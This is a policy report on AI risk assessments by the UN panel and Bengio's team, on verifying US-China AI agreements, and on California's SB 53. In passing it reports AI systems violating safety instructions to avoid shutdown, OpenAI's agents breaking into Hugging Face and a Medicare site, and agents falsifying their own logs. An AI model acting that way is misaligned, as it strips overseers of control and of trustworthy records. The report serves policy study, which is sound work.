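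The UN panel's wording on hacking is weaker than that of the best single studies. The panel devotes a box to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that AISI tested in April. Most of the box is about how the model finds flaws in software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Finding flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. The box leaves out AISI's result that the model could take over a simulated company network without human help. A government could learn more from that result about what an attacker could do.

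The panel understated the increase when it wrote that advanced models had caused a "1,000% surge" in the monthly discovery of flaws in the Firefox browser. By its own figures, security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, an increase of at least 1,300%.

On biological weapons, the panel's phrase "studies show" is stronger than the best single study supports. The largest laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues, found no significant difference between novices with and without AI, although it was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The phrase may be fair if the panel was thinking of knowledge tests, on which models do very well, but those tests don't measure whether a novice can succeed in a laboratory. The panel does list the subject among the areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. Its executive summary omits this caveat but also makes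 a weaker claim, that AI "may allow" novices to misuse biotechnology.

The panel is also firmer than Bengio's team on loss of control. It wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that in laboratory settings AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Its section on agents doesn't mention that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, so officials will learn more about how divided the field is from the February report.

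Neither document has a chapter on military use, which is the largest gap for anyone concerned with global security. Such a chapter would help officials judge the several studies, published by February, in which language models took part in simulated wars. The UN probably left the subject out for diplomatic reasons. Its panel grew out of the Global Digital Compact, whose negotiators had no mandate to discuss military uses.

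### How a consensus rule changes the wording

Ressa told reporters that when the 40 people agree on a text, they "don't drift toward the most alarming claim" but build toward the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether everyone has to agree. Suppose that each of the 40 members has a 95% chance of accepting a particular sentence, regardless of what the others think. The chance that all of them accept it is

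$$0.95^{40}\approx 0.13$$

If the panel can approve a sentence despite up to four objections, the chance of approval rises to about 95%. These figures are invented, and real members influence one another, but the example shows that a sentence nearly everyone supports will usually fail under a rule of unanimity. The drafters can still get it approved by weakening it until the last objector accepts it, for instance by changing "will" to "may" or replacing a number with an adjective.

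Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", which would be right if the least worried member had set the wording. But a group that seeks a middle position will also discard claims that AI is mostly harmless, so the text may be more alarming than some members wanted. The panel's firm language on loss of control suggests that this happened at least once.

Bengio also said at the Indian summit in February that scientists writing for policymakers should claim only what they are "totally sure about", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). This protects governments from acting on false alarms, but it does less to protect them from missing a real danger that nobody has proved yet. Intelligence agencies instead publish uncertain judgements with a probability attached. The UN panel could similarly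 poll its members and publish the range of their estimates. It would then not need wording that every member could accept, and readers would see how much the members disagreed.

### From December to May

The February report went out of date fastest on hacking. At the Indian summit on 20 February, Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, praised it for explaining how AI can assist at many stages of a cyberattack, but added that "we're not yet seeing that fully autonomous". Less than eight weeks later, AISI announced that Mythos Preview had completed such an attack by itself on a simulated network without active defenders, and in May a newer version did so in 6 of 10 attempts. An official still relying on the February report would not have known this was possible.

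AISI's estimates of the trend give an idea of how much this official would have missed. Five and a half months passed between the start of December and the middle of May. If the length of hacking task a model can complete doubled every eight months, as AISI first estimated, or every 4.7 months, its later figure, it would have grown by a factor of

$$2^{5.5/8}\approx 1.6\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2^{5.5/4.7}\approx 2.25$$

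The newest models then exceeded both trends. If the next edition appears in February 2027, the evidence in the current one will be 14 months old. At the faster rate, that is enough time for a nearly eightfold increase.

The UN panel's delay was much shorter. Its report, published on 1 July, included figures from May. The report still came too early to cover the most important incident of the summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, four days after governments finished discussing the report in Geneva. The panel can probably best address this problem through its briefs on particular subjects, because it can write one in response to an event without updating the report's chapters on farming and education.

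### What governments did with the reports

At the summit in India, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, joined Bengio and Beaumont for the session on the AI Safety Report. Teo wanted to concentrate on dangers that her colleagues in Southeast Asia already faced, above all AI-generated sexual images. She said she risked losing their attention if the discussion felt too theoretical. She described a Singaporean law that requires online services to remove harmful images once someone notifies them. Singapore had introduced the law the year before, so the 2026 edition can't have influenced it. Her comments show a drawback of the edition's narrower scope, since many ministers care more about harms their voters complain about than about risks from frontier AI.

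Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advised on the report, hoped it would give politicians "stronger political spines". She thought its main value was to offer governments something better than journalism and anecdotes. Such influence is hard to trace, because a minister who has learned from the report may never cite it.

The UN panel wrote its report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states received the report, according to The National, but they had only five days to read it before the meeting began. The panel's web page offers the full report in English and French. In Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, it offers only the executive summary, which makes a general statement about AI and cyberattacks but does not mention Mythos.

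Press coverage changed the message again. Shein wrote that the panel had reached the "startling conclusion" that nobody can currently guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Her wording closely follows a statement by Bengio in the press release, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes. In the executive summary, the whole panel wrote only that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A security trade magazine's article on the February report, ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, sounded less alarming and called loss of control "hypothesized". Someone who read both Shein's and ASIS's articles could think that scientists had changed their minds between February and July.

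It is much harder to connect either report to a law or other binding decision. The main decisions of 2026 described in earlier sections have more obvious causes. Executive Order 14409 followed the release of Mythos Preview, and the British prime minister's warnings followed a letter from AISI. Both governments had better and newer information than an international panel could give them. The assessments probably matter more in countries without a testing centre, but those countries have less power over the companies that build the models.

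### The Singapore Consensus

Other scientists made the clearest use of the AI Safety Report. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting on which research would do most to make AI safe. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a complement to the AI Safety Report. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. The list of contributors includes nobody from the American testing centre.

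People from competing companies and countries could agree on research priorities because most safety research gives nobody a commercial or military advantage. For hacking, they want harder tests and tools that help defenders repair flaws faster. For biological weapons, they want more studies of uplift (how much AI helps someone make such weapons) and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. For loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and secure access for independent testers.

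The contributors explained these priorities in blunter language than either assessment used, writing that developers distribute models with biological and chemical misuse capabilities behind safeguards that "can be consistently circumvented". The subject may have made blunt language easier to agree on, since a country commits to very little by agreeing that a problem needs more research. The document is most useful to a government deciding how to spend a research budget, and less useful to one deciding whether to restrict an existing model.

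### Developers before the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. A briefing reaches states much more directly than a scientific assessment, with no need for consensus and almost no delay. Altman and Amodei also know about unreleased models and internal incidents, which a panel that relies on published research cannot cover. The Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, whereas the Geneva dialogue is a forum for discussion.

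But outside experts don't review a briefing as they do a draft of the AI Safety Report. Altman and Amodei run companies that sell the technology and would have to follow any rules that states adopted. They may have been candid, but a diplomat couldn't easily tell what they had left out. After the Hugging Face attack, even independent investigators saw only the records that OpenAI chose to give them. Developers' briefings are therefore a good way for governments to learn what to ask. To check the answers, governments need scientists who can see the same records as the developers and have no stake in the companies.

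### The comparison with the climate panel

The UN panel works very differently from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments inform climate negotiations, though many people have compared the two. IPCC scientists write long reports based on peer-reviewed research, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary line by line. Pouget and colleagues write that the whole process typically takes five to seven years. The advantage is that a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in later negotiations.

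In 2024, before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues recommended dividing the work of assessing AI between two bodies. The UN would produce a broad report every few years and involve governments closely, as the IPCC does, to give the findings political legitimacy. A separate body led by scientists would report every year on the risks of advanced AI. They thought the international network of AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council could host it. They advised against a purely scientific process at the UN, because it might dilute the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

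The UN chose something close to the arrangement they had advised against, so there are now two reports led by scientists, and governments don't approve the text of either. The panel published less than five months after its members were appointed, so speed has not been a problem. The worry about dilution was partly justified. The panel covers seven broad fields, puts security in the same chapter as the environment, and discusses biological weapons mainly in its list of gaps in the evidence. The AI Safety Report has separate chapters on cyberattacks, on biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control.

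It is too early to judge the panel's legitimacy. Scientists from rival states agreed on a text, and Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this rapid consensus as the report's true value. But the members agreed as individuals, so their governments are free to ignore them.

At the launch, a reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science without getting governments to do enough. Bengio defended the UN panel's separation from politics, saying that facts and preferences are different and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. Pouget and colleagues also note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

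For hacking and other fast-moving risks, Bengio's position is stronger, because a summary that took governments even one year to negotiate would describe models that nobody used any more. Line-by-line approval might work better for slower subjects, such as AI's effects on employment. The comparison with climate science is also weak because AI assessments largely depend on developers for data, and copying the IPCC's procedures wouldn't change that. Climate scientists can measure ocean temperatures without relying on oil companies, but the UN panel wrote that even government experts mostly receive the test data that AI developers choose to share.

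### The missing policy options

Neither Bengio's team nor the UN panel has a mandate to recommend policies. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to test models before release. The reporter said that the US government had just restored access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models after withdrawing it. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the panel's role. Ressa added that this restraint made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

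Yet Bengio had told the summit in India that something was missing between the evidence and the political decision. He suggested that natural scientists, economists and social scientists set out reasonable options for policymakers, including doing nothing, and describe the likely consequences of each without recommending one. For example, they could compare voluntary reporting of AI incidents with a legal duty to report within 72 hours. They could estimate how much sooner governments would have learned about past incidents under each, and what it would have cost companies to comply.

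The IPCC already does some of this through a working group that assesses ways to reduce emissions. In that respect the AI assessments do less than the IPCC, the model people compare them with. The UN panel also makes recommendations without setting out the alternatives. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments, developers and scientists. A reader can't tell what other options the panel considered or why it preferred these. A list of options with their costs would be more transparent than occasional advice in a report that officially gives none.

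The UN may not be the best place to write such a list. The United States has already opposed a General Assembly resolution on military AI because it feared global governance. It would probably object to policy options published under the UN's name for the same reason, and its objection would matter more than most countries' because it has about 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. The OECD and the network of safety institutes have fewer members, but the United States belongs to both.

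## Verifying an AI agreement between rival states

Most plans for limiting the dangers of advanced AI need the cooperation of the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models. Each government would want to know that the other was keeping its promises. The methods for checking this are called *verification*, and for AI most are still proposals.

In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In November, according to the US Treasury Secretary, their leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other is complying.

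### Deterrence by sabotage

Some analysts think rival states could restrain each other without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a race to superintelligence would invite sabotage. (They use the word for AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, while the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind.) The first state to build such a system might use it to dominate the others or might lose control of it, and either risk would give rivals good reason to stop the project.

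Rival states would also have the means to spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its power supply or, in the extreme case, fire missiles at the data centre. A government that expects this has little to gain from racing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They present it as a description of what may soon exist between major powers and deny that they are advocating attacks. They want governments to keep it stable, for instance by making clear how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

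Mutual deterrence is appealing because it requires no trust and no signed agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that it slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But the paper finds it implausible that deterrence would stop progress permanently, and warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation.

The argument's biggest weakness is that AI projects are hard to observe. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is running a customer chatbot or training a dangerous model. The most capable systems may never be used outside the company that built them. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service would often know less than the developer, so it could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

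Deterrence also needs a red line that both sides can recognise. The use of a nuclear weapon is an obvious one, but AI systems improve gradually and there is no agreed test for superintelligence. The United States keeps its own threshold for dangerous hacking ability classified, so a rival can't know how to stay below it.

A state might also strike too early. Suppose its hackers have a 60% chance of halting a rival's project today, but expect this to fall to 20% within a year as the rival improves its security. Waiting would give the government better information about whether the project was dangerous, but by then it might have to choose between missiles and doing nothing. *Against racing to AGI* calls this outcome dangerously unstable. Better security at AI companies, though desirable for almost every other reason, could therefore weaken this form of deterrence.

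The strength of the argument depends on technical facts that nobody has established, including whether a rival could see superintelligence coming early enough to act and whether the victim could distinguish an attack from an ordinary failed training run. Sabotage might delay a project by years, or only by weeks if the developer has copies of the trained model elsewhere. It is also unclear whether a lead of a few months would be decisive, and if it wouldn't, rivals would have much less reason to attack.

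### Six ways to check

States that prefer an agreement also need to know what their rivals are building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been through formal peer review, divides verification into parts. Inspectors must confirm that each party used its computers as it declared, and that the resulting models have the properties the agreement requires. They must also make sure that known data centres are not doing undeclared work and that no party has a hidden data centre.

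The proposals cover uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, roughly the scale of frontier development. One possible rule is that before deploying a frontier model widely, developers must test whether it can help people build weapons of mass destruction. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification for such rules.

| Layer | What it would check | How a state might evade it | Readiness |
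|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Whether the chips' own logs match the declared work | Tamper with the chips or their supply | Some features are common, but verification needs research |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Disguise the data or route it around the taps | Needs research and new equipment |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Falsify records or interfere with the sensors | Needs research and new equipment |
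| Whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of violations | Involve only a few loyal people | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts are consistent | Coach them to lie | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Whether spies or intercepted messages reveal violations | Hide the work or plant false information | Agencies can do this now |

Features inside the chips could give the clearest view of what the chips did, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. China would have to accept that an American-designed chip had no back door, and owners might need to replace chips that were not secure enough. Taps and sensors would avoid some of these problems because both countries could examine the devices first, and technicians could then attach them to existing chips.

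Baker and colleagues outline plausible solutions to all the technical problems they identified, but they expect that states could get around the hardware-based layers until research has advanced considerably. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, especially in a country that punishes whistleblowers.

Several imperfect checks can still add up to a good one. If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed is

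$$1-0.6^6\approx 0.95$$

With only the three personnel-based layers, the chance of detection falls to 78%. Even this is too optimistic, because a state that confined its secret to a few loyal people would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If these two always failed together, the chance would be 64%. The benefit of adding a layer therefore depends on how likely it is to detect what the others miss.

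Even perfect verification would not make a badly chosen rule useful. Inspectors might correctly confirm that a model scored below the permitted level on a test that was a poor measure of danger. An agreement therefore also needs evidence about how well its tests measure danger, of the kind that the trials of novices in laboratories were meant to provide.

### Checking one data centre

A simplified example shows how power meters could help. A country declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second. In 90 days, they could perform at most

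$$10^4\times10^{15}\times(90\times86{,}400)\approx7.8\times10^{25}$$

operations. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The inspectors read the power meters and estimate that the chips averaged 40% of their maximum, or about $3.1\times10^{25}$ operations in total.

The operator declares that it used $2.0\times10^{25}$ operations to train a model and $0.6\times10^{25}$ to answer customers' questions. To check the training run, the inspectors ask for copies of the model saved at many points along the way. They choose some at random and repeat the work between one copy and the next on a small cluster that both countries guard. If the operator had faked 5% of these stretches, and every repeat of a faked stretch exposed it, 60 random repeats would catch at least one with a probability of

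$$1-0.95^{60}\approx0.95$$

The inspectors then add up the declared work, which comes to $2.6\times10^{25}$ operations and leaves $0.5\times10^{25}$ unexplained. If their estimate from the power meters could be wrong by up to 10%, or about $0.3\times10^{25}$, measurement error alone can't account for the gap. The operator may have forgotten to declare some failed experiments, or it may have trained a second model, and the inspectors can now ask about both possibilities.

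But a cheat that kept its secret work below $0.3\times10^{25}$ operations could escape notice. The EU's AI Act uses $10^{25}$ operations of training as a threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, and a cheat could secretly reach that amount at this data centre in less than ten months. The inspectors would eventually notice a shortfall in every period if their errors varied randomly, but not if they had misjudged how much electricity the chips need.

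Baker and colleagues include two problems in their list of needed research: estimating how much power a given task should use, and detecting data designed to fool the repeat calculations. Meters in a declared building also could not reveal a second building that the country had not declared, so inspectors would still need intelligence and human sources.

### From scientists to diplomats

Chinese and Western scientists have discussed such ideas mainly in *Track 2* dialogues, talks between non-officials of different states that aim to inform official diplomacy. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing helped convene them. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has held separate talks with Tsinghua on AI and national security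 since 2019.

Participants in the International Dialogues paid more attention to verification over time. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research that would let states verify safety claims made by developers and potentially by other states. They also wanted national authorities to work together on incident reporting. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set red lines that others could verify.

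Such talks can give diplomats a tested proposal when they want one, and they let scientists explore ideas that would commit a government if an official raised them. But the participants can't promise anything, and their influence is hard to trace. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of the Venice proposal, but neither government credited the scientists in its announcement.

Government-funded research had a clearer effect on nuclear testing. From 1976, government scientists from many countries worked out how to share and analyse seismic data to detect underground explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed 20 years later, and its monitoring system built on their work. For AI, Baker and colleagues still list funding among the challenges. They suggest that government institutes like AISI, or the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, could provide it. They also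 want pilot programmes and competitions to defeat the proposed devices. Without such work, negotiators who suddenly wanted an agreement would have to rely on untried methods.

### Two names for one dialogue

The United States and China began official talks on AI before Trump's second term. Diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control over nuclear weapons. Officials discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

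Trump publicly played down AI before Xi arrived in Washington in September, writing that it would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports. As the visit ended on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. China published its version the next day.

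*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised it "in November 2026". The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "Super Intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

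The governments differed more in how they explained the dialogue's purpose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. A Chinese spokesman described the dialogue as a path towards AI "for good and for all" and wanted the UN to have a central role in governing the technology (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). The United States has opposed giving international bodies such a role, so the two governments will probably find it easier to discuss Bessent's topics.

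The agreement left out the most important details. It did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, as *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, points out. In November, Bessent still described the channel as unfinished. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrases him as saying that the two countries "are establishing" it. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

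When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. It is unclear whether specialists held the promised exchange separately or the governments counted the leaders' conversation as that exchange.

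The same day, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in all major military actions, which went beyond the earlier statement on nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this appeared in no written statement after the talks, and the public knows of it mainly through Bessent. China could later describe it differently without contradicting any agreed text.

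### Would the incident channel work?

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country is a likely reason to use the planned US-China channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said both governments would first need to make their own large companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system.

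The Medicare breach shows why domestic reporting matters. If the agent had entered a Chinese hospital's network instead, the US government would have had nothing to send through the channel until OpenAI discovered the breach nearly two months later. If the company had then delayed its report, the wait would have been even longer. Chinese officials might have found the agent first and suspected an American attack.

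The channel would then be useful for explaining that the attack was an accident, but China would need a reason to believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. The company's logs could support it, although some of the agents in the Hugging Face case had falsified entries in their own logs. Verification research usually concentrates on data centres and training runs. This channel would benefit more from tamper-proof records that a rival could examine without seeing the rest of a company's work.

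No technical finding can be shown to have led to the channel. VOA links it to the Hugging Face attack, and some influence is plausible because the detailed reports on the attack came out a month before the summit. But the governments named no incident, test or study in their announcements. Hungary's Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports that earlier talks had already covered a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. There is even less sign that the verification literature had an influence, because the announcements contain no limits that an inspector could check.

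The influence of the summer's investigations will be easier to trace if later documents show the two governments adopting something like the US agencies' October definition of a control incident as the threshold for notification.

### Intrusion, cheating and partial checks

Many people doubt that rival states would ever let each other inspect their most valuable technology. A visitor to a data centre might steal a model, and power readings alone could reveal something about a secret project. Even British testers had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at its release, and Chinese inspectors would presumably face greater resistance.

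Baker and colleagues hope to solve this with devices that reveal only whether a party has complied. British and Norwegian scientists have built a similar detector for nuclear disarmament, which measures a sealed container and displays only whether it passed. But both sides must trust the device, and an AI workload is much more complicated than a piece of plutonium. Whoever operated the verification equipment might also be able to use it to switch off another country's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

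Sceptics can also point to the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The treaty had no inspections, so this case is a better argument against unverified promises than against verification. But it does show that a major power may cheat when the stakes are high. A secret lead in AI could be similarly tempting, which makes a cap on frontier development one of the hardest agreements to verify.

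Narrower agreements may need less thorough checks. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. AI negotiators could similarly start by having each country declare its largest data centres, which satellites could partly confirm. They could also agree to keep AI from helping terrorists with biological weapons. Neither government would gain much by breaking this rule, so occasional cheating would matter less.

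This is the most convincing approach for now, but it fits the reported military agreement poorly. The six layers were designed for thousands of chips working for months, and a system that selects targets could run on far fewer. A commander who expects to lose a battle also has a strong reason to speed up decisions by leaving them to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their opponents. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough.

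### Staying ahead

Bessent believes that American security depends mainly on keeping a technical lead. He said in the CNBC interview that the best defence was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Trump was blunter, telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". This view has some merit, because a country with the best models can find flaws in its own software before an attacker does, and it doesn't have to trust anyone else's declarations.

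But Bessent was wrong to support his case by saying that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare website, and a lead over China did not prevent either. The lead may also be short, since the American and British estimates put leading open-weight models only four to eight months behind. Defenders can repair a lot in that time, but only if they start immediately.

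Pursuing a lead can also make rivals more fearful. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Baker and colleagues think that verifying how foreign customers use American chips could replace some of these sweeping bans, so that American companies could sell more without helping a foreign military. Even officials who rely on a lead therefore have a reason to fund verification research.

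## Advice to legislators: California and the US Congress

Legislatures, unlike testing centres and scientific panels, can turn technical advice into rules that bind AI companies. California did so in September 2025 with SB 53, the first American law on frontier models. A group of experts had advised the state three months earlier, so the law shows which parts of their advice legislators accepted. Congress has passed no comparable law. It closed its technology assessment office in 1995, and its members now rely on two research agencies with many other duties, on outside witnesses, and on temporary staff whom other organisations often pay.

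### A veto that asked for evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to turn off AI models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that developers would have had to get an independent audit every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties for a first violation could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost.

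Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. Wiener replied that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill, and he denied that it lacked empirical support (Office of Senator Scott Wiener).

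Lack of evidence was probably not the only reason for the veto. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes SB 1047 as the main target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists that session, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google thanked Newsom after the veto. Newsom criticised the bill for missing small models and for being too strict with large ones that do basic tasks, and more evidence about AI would not have settled which of these problems to fix first.

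Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, to lead a study. Li had criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. But the 24 experts who reviewed the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill.

### What the experts wrote

The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025, after more than 60 people and organisations had commented on a draft. It relied on Bengio's AI Safety Report, developers' system cards and the history of other industries. The group also considered evidence of harms that have not yet occurred, and pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive.

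Bommasani and colleagues draw much of their argument from history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies did not fully share what they knew about the climate. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States didn't require belts in new cars until 1968. They think a delay like that would be too risky with AI. Some respondents objected that AI companies publish far more about safety than tobacco or oil companies did. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

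The California Report on Frontier AI Policy gave Governor Newsom little analysis of AI's trajectory. According to the report, experts disagree about whether AI will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and there is some evidence for each view, so it concentrates on how to govern under that uncertainty. Its main proposal is "evidence-generating" policy, meaning rules that make companies and others produce the information that later decisions will need. Developers were disclosing little about some of these subjects. In a 2024 index of their openness, their average score for disclosing how people and businesses use their models, and with what effects, was 15%.

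### The advice and the law

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the experts' advice with the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | Experts' advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose more about training data, safety, security, testing and effects on society | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, but nothing on training data or wider effects |
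| Outside evaluation | Protect independent testers from legal threats and have outsiders check companies' claims | Large developers must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but need not hire any |
| Incident reporting | Start with a narrow definition; make developers report and let users do so | Developers must report four kinds of incident, usually within 15 days, and the public may report them |
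| Whistleblowers | Consider covering dangers that break no law, and weigh whether to include contractors | Covers such dangers, but only for employees whose job is to deal with the risk |
| Thresholds | Don't use computing power alone, and avoid general measures of company size | More than $10^{26}$ operations of training, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |

The experts clearly influenced the law's wording, as several of the findings at its start repeat sentences from their summary almost word for word. The summary names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The corresponding finding in the law omits third-party evaluations but keeps the other two.

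This omission can't have come from the experts, who called outside assessment essential. The most likely cause is the earlier opposition to SB 1047, since compulsory audits were one of that bill's most demanding features. There was also a technical reason for caution, because some respondents had told the group that outside evaluators lacked common standards and struggled to get access to models. But the legislature also didn't protect independent testers from legal threats, which it could have done without waiting for standards.

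The law's reporting deadlines and fines probably also came from negotiation, since Bommasani and colleagues didn't recommend specific ones. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, compared with three under SB 1047, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

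SB 53's thresholds depart furthest from the experts' advice. The experts thought computing power might work as a first filter and warned that measures of company size could miss small but influential developers such as China's DeepSeek. SB 53 combines computing power with company revenue, even though Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because its threshold depended on size. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model with $5\times10^{26}$ operations must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it needs no safety framework and is exempt from the law's fines, which apply only to large developers. A company with $10 billion in revenue that used $0.9\times10^{26}$ operations would have no duties under the law.

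The experts would have preferred thresholds based on dangerous capabilities or actual use, but they doubted that existing tests were trustworthy enough, and a company can't know its test results before it has trained the model. They accepted revenue thresholds because legislators also wanted to spare smaller companies. The law tells the state's technology department to recommend updates every year. The department must consider how early, how simply and how verifiably a company can tell whether the law applies to it. These considerations are close to the three practical criteria in the expert report.

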